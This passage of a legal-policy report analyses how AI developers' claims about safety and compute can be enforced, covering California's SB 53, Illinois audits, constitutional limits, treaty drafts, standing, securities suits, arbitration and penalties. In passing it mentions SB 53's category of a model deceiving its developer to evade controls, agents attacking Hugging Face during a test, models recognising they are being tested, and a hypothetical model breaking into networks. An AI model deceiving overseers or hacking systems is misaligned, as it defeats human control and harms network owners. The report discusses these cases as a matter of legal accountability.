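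| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside assessors, and must then comply with that framework.

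This last requirement can turn a pledge into a legal duty. If a signatory of the White House accord wrote in its California framework that it would hire an external auditor by 31 December, and then didn't, the Attorney General could sue it for breach. The company could avoid this by first changing the framework to withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

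SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model or about how the developer manages that risk. A false claim that a model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent would fit this description. A false figure for training compute probably would not, unless it affected a statement about risk or compliance with the framework. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also covers smaller developers of frontier models, but the section on penalties mentions only large ones.

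Compute matters more in deciding whether SB 53 applies. If a developer claims that its largest run took 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the Attorney General would presumably have to prove that it took more than 10²⁶. The legislature seems to have expected this problem. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

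SB 53's duty to report incidents covers only four kinds. Three involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring out such behaviour doesn't count. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills, apparently without injuring anyone. OpenAI and California could reasonably disagree about whether the attack belongs in the fourth category.

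Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents for reporting a violation, with reasonable cause, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside reviewers such as METR are not on that list, so an employee who told METR about a violation would have to rely on other laws or the terms of the review for protection.

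*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. The law's text supports the first part of this description more clearly than the second. Companies must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and the Attorney General can sue, but SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to examine its models or records before a dispute begins.

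Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or within 90 days of first qualifying as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification the significant new requirement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

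The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. An official who wanted to see the redacted text might therefore have to go to court.

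The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which largely means whether it followed its own framework. An auditor could find that a company had followed a weak framework perfectly. The auditor could also check the compute total if the framework relied on one, but the law does not require a separate count of chips or training runs.

Illinois also has something close to a licence condition, though it looks more like a registration than a permit. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The law gives private individuals no right to sue for violations (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

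California added two laws in September 2026 that deal mainly with the reviewers. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), creates a framework for independent verification organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework the first of its kind in the nation (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law appears to require developers to hire a reviewer, but both could still matter if a contract, an insurer or a later statute required developers to choose one who meets California's standards.

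The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion. The EU's cap of 3 per cent of turnover is 600 times higher for the larger company. A state could seek penalties for several violations at once, and a lawsuit would bring publicity, but a developer determined to keep a secret could afford the fine. Federal law could also displace these statutes. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and Duball reports that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules.

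### American limits on compulsion

A legislature that wanted stronger powers would have to respect the US Constitution. Courts have settled some of the limits it sets, but nobody yet knows exactly how most of them apply to AI developers.

**Jury trial.** In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks to fine them. The SEC had imposed a $300,000 penalty on a hedge fund manager and his firm through its own in-house judge. The Court ruled against the SEC because the claim closely resembled fraud under the common law, the judge-made law that American courts inherited from England.

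A federal agency that wanted to fine a developer for lying to investors about its compute would therefore have to go to court. It is less clear whether the agency would have to do so to fine a developer for failing to file a compute report, because the common law had no similar claim. The Court left in place a 1977 decision that let an agency impose fines for unsafe workplaces without a jury, and did not draw a precise line between fines that require a jury and fines that don't.

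Jarkesy doesn't threaten the state laws in the same way. The U.S. Constitution's right to a jury in civil cases applies only in federal courts, although most states have their own version. SB 53 also requires the Attorney General to sue for the fine instead of letting officials impose it themselves. The ruling doesn't affect the refund contract, because parties who agree to arbitration give up a jury voluntarily.

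**Delegation to private bodies.** In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. It has since allowed private organisations to help a public agency if the agency keeps control. In 2025, the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculates how much money is needed. It did so because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

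Illinois' audits fit this pattern, since the auditor reports, the Attorney General decides whether to sue and a judge decides the case. A federal law under which a finding by METR automatically took a model off the market would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary and covered only one kind of sanction, but it suggests that a private AI reviewer should not make the final decision on whether a company can stay in business.

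**Compelled inspection.** Government inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a private business if the owner refuses. The Supreme Court established this for workplace safety inspections in 1978. An agency can get such a warrant more easily than police can get one for a criminal search. In 2015, the Court ruled that hotels must have a chance to contest police demands for guest records in front of a neutral decision-maker. A demand for a developer's scheduler logs would probably need the same safeguard.

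The Court has recognised an exception for only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Supporters of surprise inspections could argue that advanced AI is dangerous enough to be the fifth. Developers could reply that the exception depends partly on a long history of regulation, which AI lacks. A developer might also cite a 1989 case to claim that a compulsory private audit is a government search. In that case, the Court treated drug tests as government searches when federal rules required private railways to carry them out. But the Court found the tests reasonable, and an audit of business records is less intrusive than a urine test.

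**Compelled speech.** Governments can usually make a business disclose plain facts about what it sells if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. They face a much stricter test when they make a company express an opinion. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because it thought this probably forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

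A developer required to state how many FLOP it used is disclosing something close to a fact, even if engineers disagree about what to count. An estimate of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion. California might answer that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own method and conclusions, and mainly requires it to disclose what it found. That seems a strong reply, but a court would still have to decide how to classify the disclosure.

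The government cannot avoid all these limits by attaching conditions to contracts or funding. It can insist on auditing a model it is buying, since the audit concerns the purchase. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring organisations that received money for AIDS work to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the programme the government was funding. A contract that required a developer to endorse the government's view of AI risk could have the same defect.

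### Why a treaty binds states

Two published drafts of an AI treaty would set limits far below what leading developers now use. One accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The model declared at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used almost ten times the limit, so its training run would be banned however the argument about recomputation was settled.

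Neither draft makes the developer a party. Under Article IV of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each state promises not to carry out such training or let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so. The state then has to pass and enforce a law against the training. If the state does nothing, it has broken the treaty, but the developer may not have broken any law.

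The dispute clause, Article XI, follows the same logic. Suppose one country suspects that a company in another has trained a model above the limit:

1. The first country notifies the second, along with the treaty's Executive Council of 15 states and the head of its technical staff.
2. The second country acknowledges the message within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the first country can ask the council to help decide it, and can request an inspection. A majority of the council must approve the inspection, and the second country must then open the site within 24 hours.
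4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

The developer has no role in these steps. It cannot start a case, answer the accusation or appeal, and it would have to persuade its own government to defend it. The council is also a political body, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with only the United States and China. If each had one vote, they could settle a dispute between themselves only by agreeing.

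Only a developer's government can withdraw from the treaty, and the draft requires it to give 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips, so a developer could lose its data centres because of a decision it opposed. The state might refuse, and the other states would then have to choose between sanctions, force and acceptance.

Even a binding international judgment may have no direct effect inside a country. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens, because the authorities had not told them promptly that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas, because Congress had not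 passed a law implementing the judgment. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, later that year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to American chemical companies through a statute Congress passed in 1998, which requires them to report certain activities and accept international inspectors. If a company refuses an inspection, officials need a warrant from a judge. An AI treaty would need a similar law, and a judge would have to be available quickly for the United States to meet the draft's 24-hour deadline.

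A treaty can also require companies to sign contracts with an international body. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore for minerals on the deep seabed needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. A special chamber of judges in Hamburg can hear disputes about these contracts, and the company can be a party. An AI treaty could similarly require a developer to sign a contract with the treaty's agency before training a model above a set size. The developer could then respond in its own name to an accusation about its compute. In return, it would owe its obligations directly to the agency, and any national law implementing the treaty would still apply.

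## Who may bring a case, and how a ruling is enforced

Suppose a developer claims in its sales contracts, its advertisements and the prospectus for its first public sale of shares that its new model cannot break into a company's network without human help. The developer knows the claim is false, because the model broke in unaided in 12 of 100 attempts in the developer's own tests. To bring a case over the false claim, each claimant also needs standing, the legal right to bring this particular complaint before this particular body.

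| Who | Forum | What they must show | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Its own procedure or a court | The developer broke a rule that the regulator enforces | Other priorities, or no knowledge of the tests |
| Customer | The court or tribunal named in the contract | A broken promise and a loss | A clause that limits the developer's liability |
| Investor | A US federal or state court | An important falsehood and a loss on the shares | Linking the shares and the loss to the false statement |
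| Competitor | A US federal court | False advertising cost it sales or reputation | Proving why customers chose the other product |
| Injured outsider | Usually a court where the harm occurred | The developer's carelessness caused the harm | The developer holds the logs |
| Public-interest group | A state court | In California, a loss of money or property | Federal courts would probably turn it away |
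| Reviewer | Whatever its contract provides | The developer broke that contract | The false claim cost the reviewer nothing |
| Another state | An international court or treaty body | The developer's home state broke an obligation | The home state has not consented |

Who can sue depends largely on where the developer made the claim. If it appeared only in a sales contract, competitors could not sue for false advertising, and investors who never saw it would have a weak case.

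A false compute figure would give fewer people a case. If the model declared at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP actually took 1.15 × 10²⁵ to train, the European Commission and the customer with the refund clause could both act. But customers rarely choose a model for its training compute, so a competitor would struggle to show that it lost sales because of the figure.

Regulators can sue without having suffered a loss. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November.

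A customer's case is simplest when they can put a price on what they didn't receive. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* describes a proposed class action over two subscription plans. Anthropic allegedly marketed them as giving five and 20 times the usage of cheaper plans, when they gave far less. If that is true, a subscriber could ask for part of the price back. But many consumer contracts require individual arbitration, and few people would spend months trying to recover a few hundred dollars.

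A company whose network the model broke into could sue for negligence even if it had never read the developer's claim. It could use the developer's test results as evidence that the developer knew of the danger, but it would first have to prove that this model carried out the break-in.

A reviewer such as METR could sue if a developer withdrew access it had promised, but not merely because the developer lied to somebody else. The reviewer's staff could still report the lie to a regulator. SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop individuals from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

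### Concrete harm in federal courts

American federal courts decide only disputes in which the claimant has a personal stake. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court said a claimant must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant probably caused, and that a court could probably remedy.

TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, flagged people whose first and last names matched those on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people under a law that lets consumers claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving financial loss. A jury found for them, and an appeals court set the award at about $40 million.

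The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case could sue TransUnion over the false flags in their files. TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, and the Court compared this to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same flag, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period in question. At the same sum per person, the award would fall from about $40 million to $9.1 million.

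*Standing and Privacy Harms* criticises the ruling because Congress had expressly given these people a right to sue and the jury had found TransUnion at fault. The objection is serious, especially when a harm is real but hard to price. While the ruling stands, though, Congress could not let everyone who reads a false AI claim sue in federal court just by offering each of them $1,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* suggests that the decision may guide cases about other statutes.

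Under this test, a customer that paid extra for a safe model has suffered a concrete loss, while somebody who read the advertisement and bought nothing has not. A hospital that fears the model will break into its network could ask a judge to order precautions if the danger were substantial and imminent, but it could not get damages for the risk alone.

A law requiring developers to publish their test results would help some claimants. A person who never received the results might have an "informational injury", but would still need to show that not having them caused harm. A hospital that bought the wrong security software because it lacked the results could probably show that.

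State courts follow their own rules on standing. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups rely on the state's unfair competition law and say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers.

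A federal court would probably reject that argument. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that medical associations could not gain standing by spending money to oppose the government's rules on an abortion drug. California's highest court, however, ruled in 2023 that a doctors' association could base standing on staff time it had diverted to protect its existing mission, as long as the time was not spent on the lawsuit. The nonprofits may therefore have standing in California's courts, but they would still have to persuade a judge to halt the work of five companies, which is much harder than getting one false claim corrected.

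### Competitors and false advertising

The federal Lanham Act lets businesses sue over false or misleading advertising. In *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014), the Supreme Court decided which businesses can sue under it. Lexmark made printers and toner cartridges. Static Control made a chip that let other companies refurbish Lexmark's used cartridges. Static Control alleged that Lexmark had falsely told those companies that using the chip was illegal.

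Static Control did not sell cartridges, so it was not a direct competitor, but the Court unanimously let its claim proceed. A claimant needs a commercial interest in its reputation or sales, and an injury directly caused by the deception. Usually this means the advertising deceived customers into taking their business elsewhere. The law firm Katten notes that the commercial-interest requirement rules out consumer class actions, so deceived customers have to rely on other laws.

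Suppose two developers compete for a $50 million contract with a hospital, and the hospital's emails show that it chose the first developer because that developer's model supposedly could not break into networks. The losing developer has a strong case. If ten developers had competed, each of the nine losers would have to show that it would probably have won.

Courts generally presume that a literally false statement in an advertisement misled customers. If the statement is accurate but misleading, a competitor that sues usually needs evidence of how customers understood it, such as a survey. A developer's comparison of its own score on a generous harness with a rival's score on a strict one might be misleading in this way, since both scores could be accurate.

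If the advertisement says that tests prove a claim, the competitor can win by showing that the tests do not prove it. The competitor therefore doesn't always have to run its own tests, which helps when the developer won't let competitors use the model. But a technical report published with a new model may not count as "commercial advertising or promotion". The Court did not decide whether Lexmark's letters counted.

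### Investors and the prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement with the SEC. The statement includes a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact it should have included. They usually don't have to prove that they read the statement or that the company meant to deceive them. This makes a claim in a prospectus much riskier for a developer than the same claim in a blog post.

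Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. Most of the filing's claims about compute are in dollars. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to spend "at least" $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and "up to" $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business into 2029. Because the first figure is a minimum and the second is a maximum, their total of $230.5 billion is neither the least nor the most Anthropic might spend.

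Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments vary for similar reasons. Anthropic redacted the total from its October filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), which cites one estimate of at least $518 billion from an earlier draft and another of up to $807 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports about $895.4 billion from the amended filing of 2 November, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion, plus another $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed dollar commitments. An investor could not prove any of these figures false just by pointing to another, because they may cover different contracts and dates. The figures also cover only what Anthropic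 expects to pay, so they don't show how many operations its chips will perform.

Anthropic also reported in the filing that $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Suppose another developer published the same figures, but serving its customers had actually cost $4 billion. The share of its $16.29 billion revenue left after those costs would then be 75 per cent, not 85. Investors would almost certainly consider that important, but they might not care about a 20 per cent error in the FLOP count for one training run.

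Damages could run to billions of dollars. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If a developer made an identical sale, and its shares fell to $75 because a false claim came to light, damages of $8 a share would total about $7.8 billion. But buyers who paid more than the offering price can count their losses only from the offering price. Somebody who bought at $111.50 on the first day and sold at $90, still above the offering price, would have lost $21.50 a share and could recover nothing under this provision.

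Investors must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case about Slack. This is easy for those who bought directly in the offering but harder for those who bought later on the market, where older shares may be mixed in. At Anthropic, holders can sell about 3.6 billion older shares before the usual waiting period ends, some of them starting on the first day.

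A separate fraud rule covers false statements outside the prospectus, including advertisements. Investors who use it must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Records of the 12 successful break-ins would be strong evidence of this.

Warnings can protect a developer, but only if they are accurate. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that a model's potential to know it was being tested was a "significant limitation" on assessing its safety. An investor who read this could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised certainty. But a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let a case against Google's parent company proceed on that basis. Anthropic's first risk factor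 avoids this problem by stating that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended ways.

The SEC can also act without waiting for investors to sue. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose (*US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). If companies do not give investors accurate information, he said, "enforcement will be present". National Law Review (2026) advises companies to test their statements about AI capabilities against data and to explain deals in which a supplier also invests in its customer. Anthropic, for example, has large contracts with Alphabet, Microsoft and Advanced Micro Devices, all of which bought its shares in a $26 billion private sale.

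Earlier SEC cases concerned simpler falsehoods. In 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), which predicts that the next cases will focus on how companies finance their growth. A disputed benchmark score is probably a low priority for the SEC unless investors lost money because of it. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Director Reflects On "Transitionary" Year For The Division* (2026) reports that the agency had closed cases that did not fit its focus on genuine harm.

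### Why companies cannot appear before the International Court of Justice

If a developer's model broke into a ministry in another country, that country's government could not take the developer to the International Court of Justice, even if the developer agreed to appear. Article 34 of the Court's Statute allows only states to be parties. The rule was carried over from the Court's predecessor in the 1920s, when most lawyers thought that international law governed relations between states and little else.

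The government could try to sue the developer's home state at the International Court of Justice for failing to prevent the attack. Both states would have to consent to the Court's authority, either for this case or in advance. The United States ended its general advance consent in 1986, and China has none in force. A treaty can include a clause that provides consent for disputes about that treaty, but no AI treaty has one.

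A developer's government can bring a claim on the developer's behalf, usually after the developer has tried the local courts. The claim then belongs to the government, which can drop or settle it. A contract between the developer and a foreign state would not give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the United Kingdom sued on behalf of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The Court ruled in 1952 that it could not hear the case, partly because the company's agreement with Iran was a contract and not a treaty between two states.

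States can write a treaty that lets companies bring cases before an international court, as they did for the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The chamber, made up of 11 judges from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, hears disputes over deep-sea mining contracts. It is open to state-sponsored companies that have a contract with the International Seabed Authority or have been refused one. The company or the Authority can bring a dispute about the contract, or about conduct by the other that directly affects its interests. The sponsoring state receives notice and can take part.

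Commercial arbitrators can hear disputes that concern only the contract, but they must refer any question about the treaty's meaning to the Chamber. Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would a judgment of their own highest court. If an AI treaty copied these rules, a developer could challenge an agency's measurement of its compute without going through its government. Arbitrators could decide how many chips had run, and judges would decide whether recomputation counted under the treaty.

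Only a narrow group can bring cases before the Chamber. A rival mining company or an environmental group could not sue a contractor there, so an AI version would need extra rules to let competitors or injured outsiders complain. The United States has not joined the treaty, and the Chamber does not appear to have decided a contractor's case yet. Its best-known decision is a 2011 advisory opinion on the duties of sponsoring states.

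### Enforcing an award in another country

If a developer loses an arbitration and refuses to pay, the customer can go to court in any country where the developer has bank accounts, data centres or other property. More than 170 states have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards except on a short list of grounds. The customer has to supply the award and the arbitration agreement, and most of the grounds for refusal apply only if the developer proves them.

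| Ground for refusal | How it could arise in the $20 million refund dispute |
|---|---|
| No valid agreement to arbitrate | The person who signed for the developer had no authority |
| No fair chance to present a case | The arbitrator relied on power records that the developer never saw |
| A decision beyond the agreement | The contract covered only the refund, but the arbitrator ordered a recall |
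| The wrong tribunal or procedure | The contract required three arbitrators, but one decided |
| An award that is not binding yet, or that a court has cancelled | A court in the country of the arbitration set the award aside |
| A subject that local law does not allow arbitrators to decide | The arbitrator ruled on whether the developer had committed a crime |
| A conflict with the enforcing country's public policy | The customer bribed the arbitrator |

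The list does not include ordinary mistakes. If the arbitrator misread the contract and counted recomputation, a court would normally still enforce the award. If only one part of the award went beyond the agreement, the court could enforce the rest.

An engineer's expert determination usually cannot be enforced under the New York Convention, because most countries do not treat it as an arbitration award. If the developer ignores the finding, the customer has to sue for breach of contract. A court may decide that case quickly, since it will not normally repeat the engineer's calculation. But the customer may then have to enforce the judgment abroad, and no treaty on judgments has nearly as many members as the New York Convention.

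The parties can solve this problem by agreeing in the contract to arbitrate any refusal to pay. The arbitrator would check that the engineer answered the right question and then order the developer to pay $20 million. This adds a step, but the customer would have an award it could enforce in most countries.

### Remedies that fit the claim

Money is the right remedy for a customer that overpaid, but it doesn't correct the false claim. A court or regulator could order the developer to publish a correction wherever the claim appeared and send it to every customer whose contract contained it. In the 1970s, the FTC ordered the maker of Listerine to state in its advertising that the mouthwash would not prevent colds. The order applied to the next $10 million of advertising, because a single notice would not have undone decades of the opposite message. In the network example, the court or regulator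 could require the developer to report the 12 break-ins in 100 attempts as prominently as its original claim.

Re-testing suits a dispute about a model that the developer has since changed. An independent tester would repeat the original test on the new version, with the same tools and effort. The order should specify who pays and who publishes the result, or the developer could rerun the test until it got a favorable result.

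Suspending a release prevents harm during the re-test, but it is expensive. If a developer with $60 billion in annual sales expected a new model to bring in a quarter of that, it would lose or postpone about $290 million in sales for each week of delay. The order should end automatically when the model passes the agreed test.

A bank guarantee makes it easier to collect money. The developer could give the customer a guarantee for $20 million, which the bank must pay when it receives the engineer's certificate that the run exceeded the limit. The customer would not have to sue or look for property to seize. If the bank charged 1 per cent, the guarantee would cost $200,000 a year. But if the engineer had answered the wrong question, the developer would have to sue to get its money back.

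Loss of market access is a harsher penalty. A government could stop buying from the developer, a cloud provider could remove the model from its marketplace, or the European Commission could restrict the model's sale. All three are possible even if the developer owns no property in the country concerned. But existing customers may depend on the model, so the authority should give them time to switch unless the danger is urgent.

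### What a penalty costs a $60 billion developer

The largest penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53 is tiny compared with the revenue of a developer that takes in $60 billion a year, or about $114,000 a minute.

| Consequence | Amount | Time to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for one violation in California, or for a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 8.8 minutes |
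| Maximum penalty for a later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 26 minutes |
| Refunds of $20 million to 50 customers | $1 billion | 6 days |
| Maximum EU fine (3 per cent of turnover) | $1.8 billion | 11 days |
| Loss for a year of a market that provides a fifth of turnover | $12 billion | 73 days |

Suppose a false claim earns the developer $100 million in extra profit. A single $1 million penalty would not deter it, even if the developer were certain to be caught. With a fine of $1.8 billion, the expected penalty exceeds the profit if the chance of being fined is above about 5.6 per cent. Refund clauses with 50 customers would have the same effect if the chance of having to refund them all were above 10 per cent, and they would not depend on a regulator.

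General consumer law may let a state seek larger sums. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. Counting this way brought Johnson & Johnson's penalty to about $302 million in a 2022 case over surgical mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

The EU cap also depends on when the Commission imposes the fine, because the law uses turnover from the preceding financial year. This matters for fast-growing companies such as AI developers. Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025, and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A fine imposed on it in 2026 could not have exceeded about $138 million, or roughly 18 hours of revenue at the third quarter's pace.
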